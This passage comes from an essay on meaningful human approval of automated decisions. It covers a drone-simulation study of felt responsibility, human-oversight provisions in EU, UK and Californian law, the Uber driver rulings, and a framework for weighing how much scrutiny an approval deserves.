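An approver who feels responsible may be more careful, so it is useful to know what produces that feeling. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Don't blame me*, using a simulated delivery drone. They recruited 280 people online and analysed the answers of 274. Each person watched ten 40-second videos of drone flights. In each flight, an alarm signalled a problem, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The person had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

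A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe. People could choose from six, four, two or one action, depending on their group. In the first nine flights, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one failure before answering a questionnaire about responsibility.

People with only one available action felt less responsible than people in each of the groups with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. Faas and colleagues compared the groups by ranking everyone's answers, and the result (*H* = 98.87) implies that the number of available actions accounts for about 36% of the variation in those ranks. People with one option also felt that they had less causal influence and less knowledge.

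People given only one option, the correct one, felt least responsible but decided more accurately and faster than any other group. The support improved decisions only in this group, which had no choice to make. Reducing the options from six to two did not significantly improve accuracy, which is surprising because even guessing should work better with fewer options.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options as long as people keep a meaningful choice, but the last flight suggests some caution. None of the available actions could have prevented that crash, yet people who had several of them still reported feeling more responsible in the questionnaire afterwards. Their feeling may have reflected the number of buttons rather than any real power over the outcome. An agency could therefore make an officer feel answerable by giving her pseudo-options, and so turn her into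 a moral crumple zone.

The experiment also leaves open how responsible people think the AI is. According to the abstract, this didn't vary between the groups, but the results include a significant difference (*H* = 11.35), which by the same conversion accounts for about 4% of the variation. The participants weren't experts and no real drone crashed, so the experiment doesn't show whether a caseworker would feel the same about a real family.

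### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act says more than most laws about what a human has to be able to do. It covers high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. Providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

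- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together these provisions cover much of what epistemic access and causal power require. Sterz and colleagues find little in the Act that corresponds to fitting intentions, although large penalties give organisations a reason to behave well.

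The Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but the duty it imposes is weak. The officer only has to be able to "remain aware" of the bias, and Green's evidence suggests that she could be fully aware of it and still approve the stop. Sterz and colleagues add that the Act leaves out other psychological problems, such as exhaustion.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Separate checks matter because two people who each wrongly confirm 30% of false matches will both confirm only 9% if they judge independently. If the second person copies the first, the figure stays at 30%. But EU or national law can lift the two-person rule for police, migration, border control and asylum work where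 it considers the rule disproportionate. Those areas include many of the situations in which a false match would do the most harm.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for new systems like the welfare software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

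### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions based on a contract, explicit consent or a law that authorises them. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

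The article doesn't say what the human has to know or do. Baum and Laux observe that, on its wording, the issue is whether a human was present in the decision chain, and a person who approves everything unread may seem to satisfy that. Guidance from European data protection regulators requires more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

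In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to rely on a token human. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise she might not get the protections of Article 22 from either company, since the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

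If a similar argument applied to the welfare software, its recommendation could already be the decision, whatever the officer did afterwards. But the ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, and it doesn't settle what happens when an agency's employee relies on the agency's own software. In either case, how much the officer relies on the output matters more than whether she has an approval button.

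In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the two sides' interests.

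This ruling helps the person the decision affects, but it doesn't require an approver to know anything. It also accepts the kind of counterfactual explanation that Pamuk criticises.

### Uber's drivers

The longest-running dispute about Article 22 concerns Uber drivers in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. In April 2021 an Amsterdam court found that software had dismissed several drivers and ordered Uber to take them back (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). This was a default judgment, made without hearing a defence. Uber had told the BBC that it deactivated accounts only after manual reviews by a specialist team (Ropes & Gray, *Uber challenged over alleged use of automated decision making*).

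In April 2023, Amsterdam's Court of Appeal found that human involvement in some of Uber's dismissals of drivers was little more than symbolic. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber also had to give drivers enough information to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it. The company couldn't withhold this information by citing trade secrets. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day.

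In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports the authority's finding that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems automatically deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings, which cut off their income from Uber. Uber intends to appeal, according to Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* (2026), a vendor's blog post.

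We may learn little from the fine about poor human review, because the authority found that no human took part in those deactivations. The 2023 ruling is more relevant to the benefits officer because people did take part in that case, and the court looked at what they contributed. A newer collective claim, Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, could test how far Article 22 extends. The foundation argues that Uber also breaks the article by setting drivers' pay and allocating rides automatically. Uber could hardly have a person approve every fare, so if the foundation wins, the company might have to find a lawful exception or a different kind of human control.

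### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". On paper, having a person merely click to approve a decision no longer stops it from counting as solely automated.

The Act doesn't define "meaningful". It requires anyone assessing a decision to consider how far profiling produced it, along with other factors it doesn't list. Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count. The Act leaves ministers, the regulator and the courts to decide questions such as whether the officer's four seconds would be enough, or four minutes without the lease.

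Failing the test also has milder consequences than before. The Act generally permits solely automated decisions unless they use specially protected data, such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. An agency could admit that its software decides and give families a person to complain to afterwards. For a family that can't pay its rent this month, that may be worse than having a careful person review the decision first, though better than having a careless person approve it.

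### Corroboration in California

California's SB 947, which became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027, specifies a task for the human when employers use automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. The text, as given in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), forbids an employer to rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If the employer relies primarily on one, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The employer may not use output that it can't corroborate or that the reviewer concludes is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

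The reviewer can use personnel files, the worker's output, witness interviews or similar evidence, but the law also lets her use the same data that the system used. Suppose software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker because his scanner shows long idle periods. A manager could open the scanner's log, see the idle periods and call the decision corroborated. This check would show whether the software had misread the log, but not whether the scanner was broken. Similarly, the officer could "corroborate" the stop by looking up the payroll record that lists the wrong address.

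An earlier version of the bill would have prevented this more effectively. In June, according to a California Legislature analysis, it required a human reviewer "to conduct an independent investigation" and compile supporting information. The final law omits those words.

The law has other strengths. The employer must give the worker a plain notice that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the output, with a person to contact. The worker can ask for a description of his data that the system used. In a legal dispute, once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that it followed the rules or didn't rely primarily on the system. But the law doesn't define "primarily", and the civil penalty is only $500 per violation.

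### What the laws require an approver to understand

An approver might understand what she is approving, the reasons for it, how the system reached it, and how reliable the system is in such cases. The laws differ on which of these she must understand.

| Law | What she is approving | The reasons | How the system reached it | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Partly: she must be able to interpret the output | No | No | Yes: its capacities and limitations |
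| GDPR, Article 22 | No | Only in regulators' guidance, which tells her to consider the relevant data | No | No |
| UK Act of 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| California's SB 947 | No | Partly: she must find support for the decision | No | No |

None of these requires the approver to know how the system reached its output. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires the company to explain this to the person affected, but someone other than the approver can write the explanation. Not requiring the approver to know this seems reasonable, since a doctor can prescribe lithium responsibly without knowing how it works.

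The weak requirements about reasons are more worrying. California comes closest to requiring the approver to examine the reasons for a decision, but only for employers. The AI Act gives many people affected by high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the main elements of a decision, so somebody at the agency will have to know them, but that person need not be the officer. No law in the table expressly requires her to know what her approval will lead to either, such as whether it also starts recovery of the money already paid. The comparison with informed consent would suggest that she should know at least this much.

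### How much each case demands

Meeting all four conditions in full for every output would take far too much work. An approver can roughly estimate how much effort an approval deserves by multiplying the chance that the output is wrong, the chance that nothing else will catch the error in time, and the irreversible harm that would result.

Suppose that 5% of routine code changes are faulty, that tests miss 10% of the faults, and that each missed fault costs £200 to fix. The average loss per change is then £1. Suppose also that 5% of decisions to stop a family's benefits are wrong, that 80% of the families affected by these errors get no correction in time, and that each of those families suffers £2,000 of lasting harm. The average loss per decision is then £80. If a ten-minute telephone call costs £5 and catches half of the errors, it saves an average of £40 for a benefit decision but only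 50p for a code change. Money is a poor measure of a family's hardship, but better measures would probably widen the gap.

The table below is the author's own application of the four conditions to three cases. Neither Sterz and colleagues nor the laws prescribe it.

| | Routine code change | Cancer-screening result | Stopping of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Some lost working time | A missed cancer or a frightening recall | A family's rent and food |
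| Reversibility | High: restore the old version | A recall ends with further tests, but a missed cancer may grow | Payments can restart, but debts or an eviction may remain |
| Independent check | Automated tests | A second radiologist for the riskiest images | Usually only an appeal, after the stop |
| Must know | What the change is for and what the tests leave out | How to read the image and where the software fails | The income rule, the evidence for each fact and the software's record on such files |
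| Must be able to | Reject the change or undo it | Overrule the software in either direction, or ask for another reading | Hold the file, question the family and refuse with lasting effect |
| Must stay in control of | A quick look at anything unusual | Close attention to every image she reads | Enough time to investigate doubtful files |
| Must intend to | Keep the program working | Find cancers without needless recalls | Pay eligible families, even if a stop would save money |

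What an approver must know, be able to do and intend depends on the particular action as well as the profession. If a code change deletes customer records that have no backup, restoring the old program won't bring them back, so the programmer needs to know exactly what the change will delete. In cancer screening, further tests will usually correct a needless recall, but a woman who is wrongly cleared may have no more tests until the next round. The radiologist's decision to clear her therefore deserves at least as much care as a decision to recall her.

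An independent check lowers the demands on the approver only if it can catch the errors she is likely to miss. A second radiologist who sees the first one's verdict may repeat it. If the coding agent misunderstood the task, the tests it wrote may contain the same mistake. The appeal does little for the family in the officer's case if the mother doesn't know about it.

The agency can also change its procedure instead of demanding more of the officer. Suppose that before stopping payments it had to write to each family, state the fact its decision depended on, and keep paying for 28 days to give them time to reply. The family could then send the officer the brother's lease before they lost any money, and she wouldn't have to guess from a payroll record where he lived.
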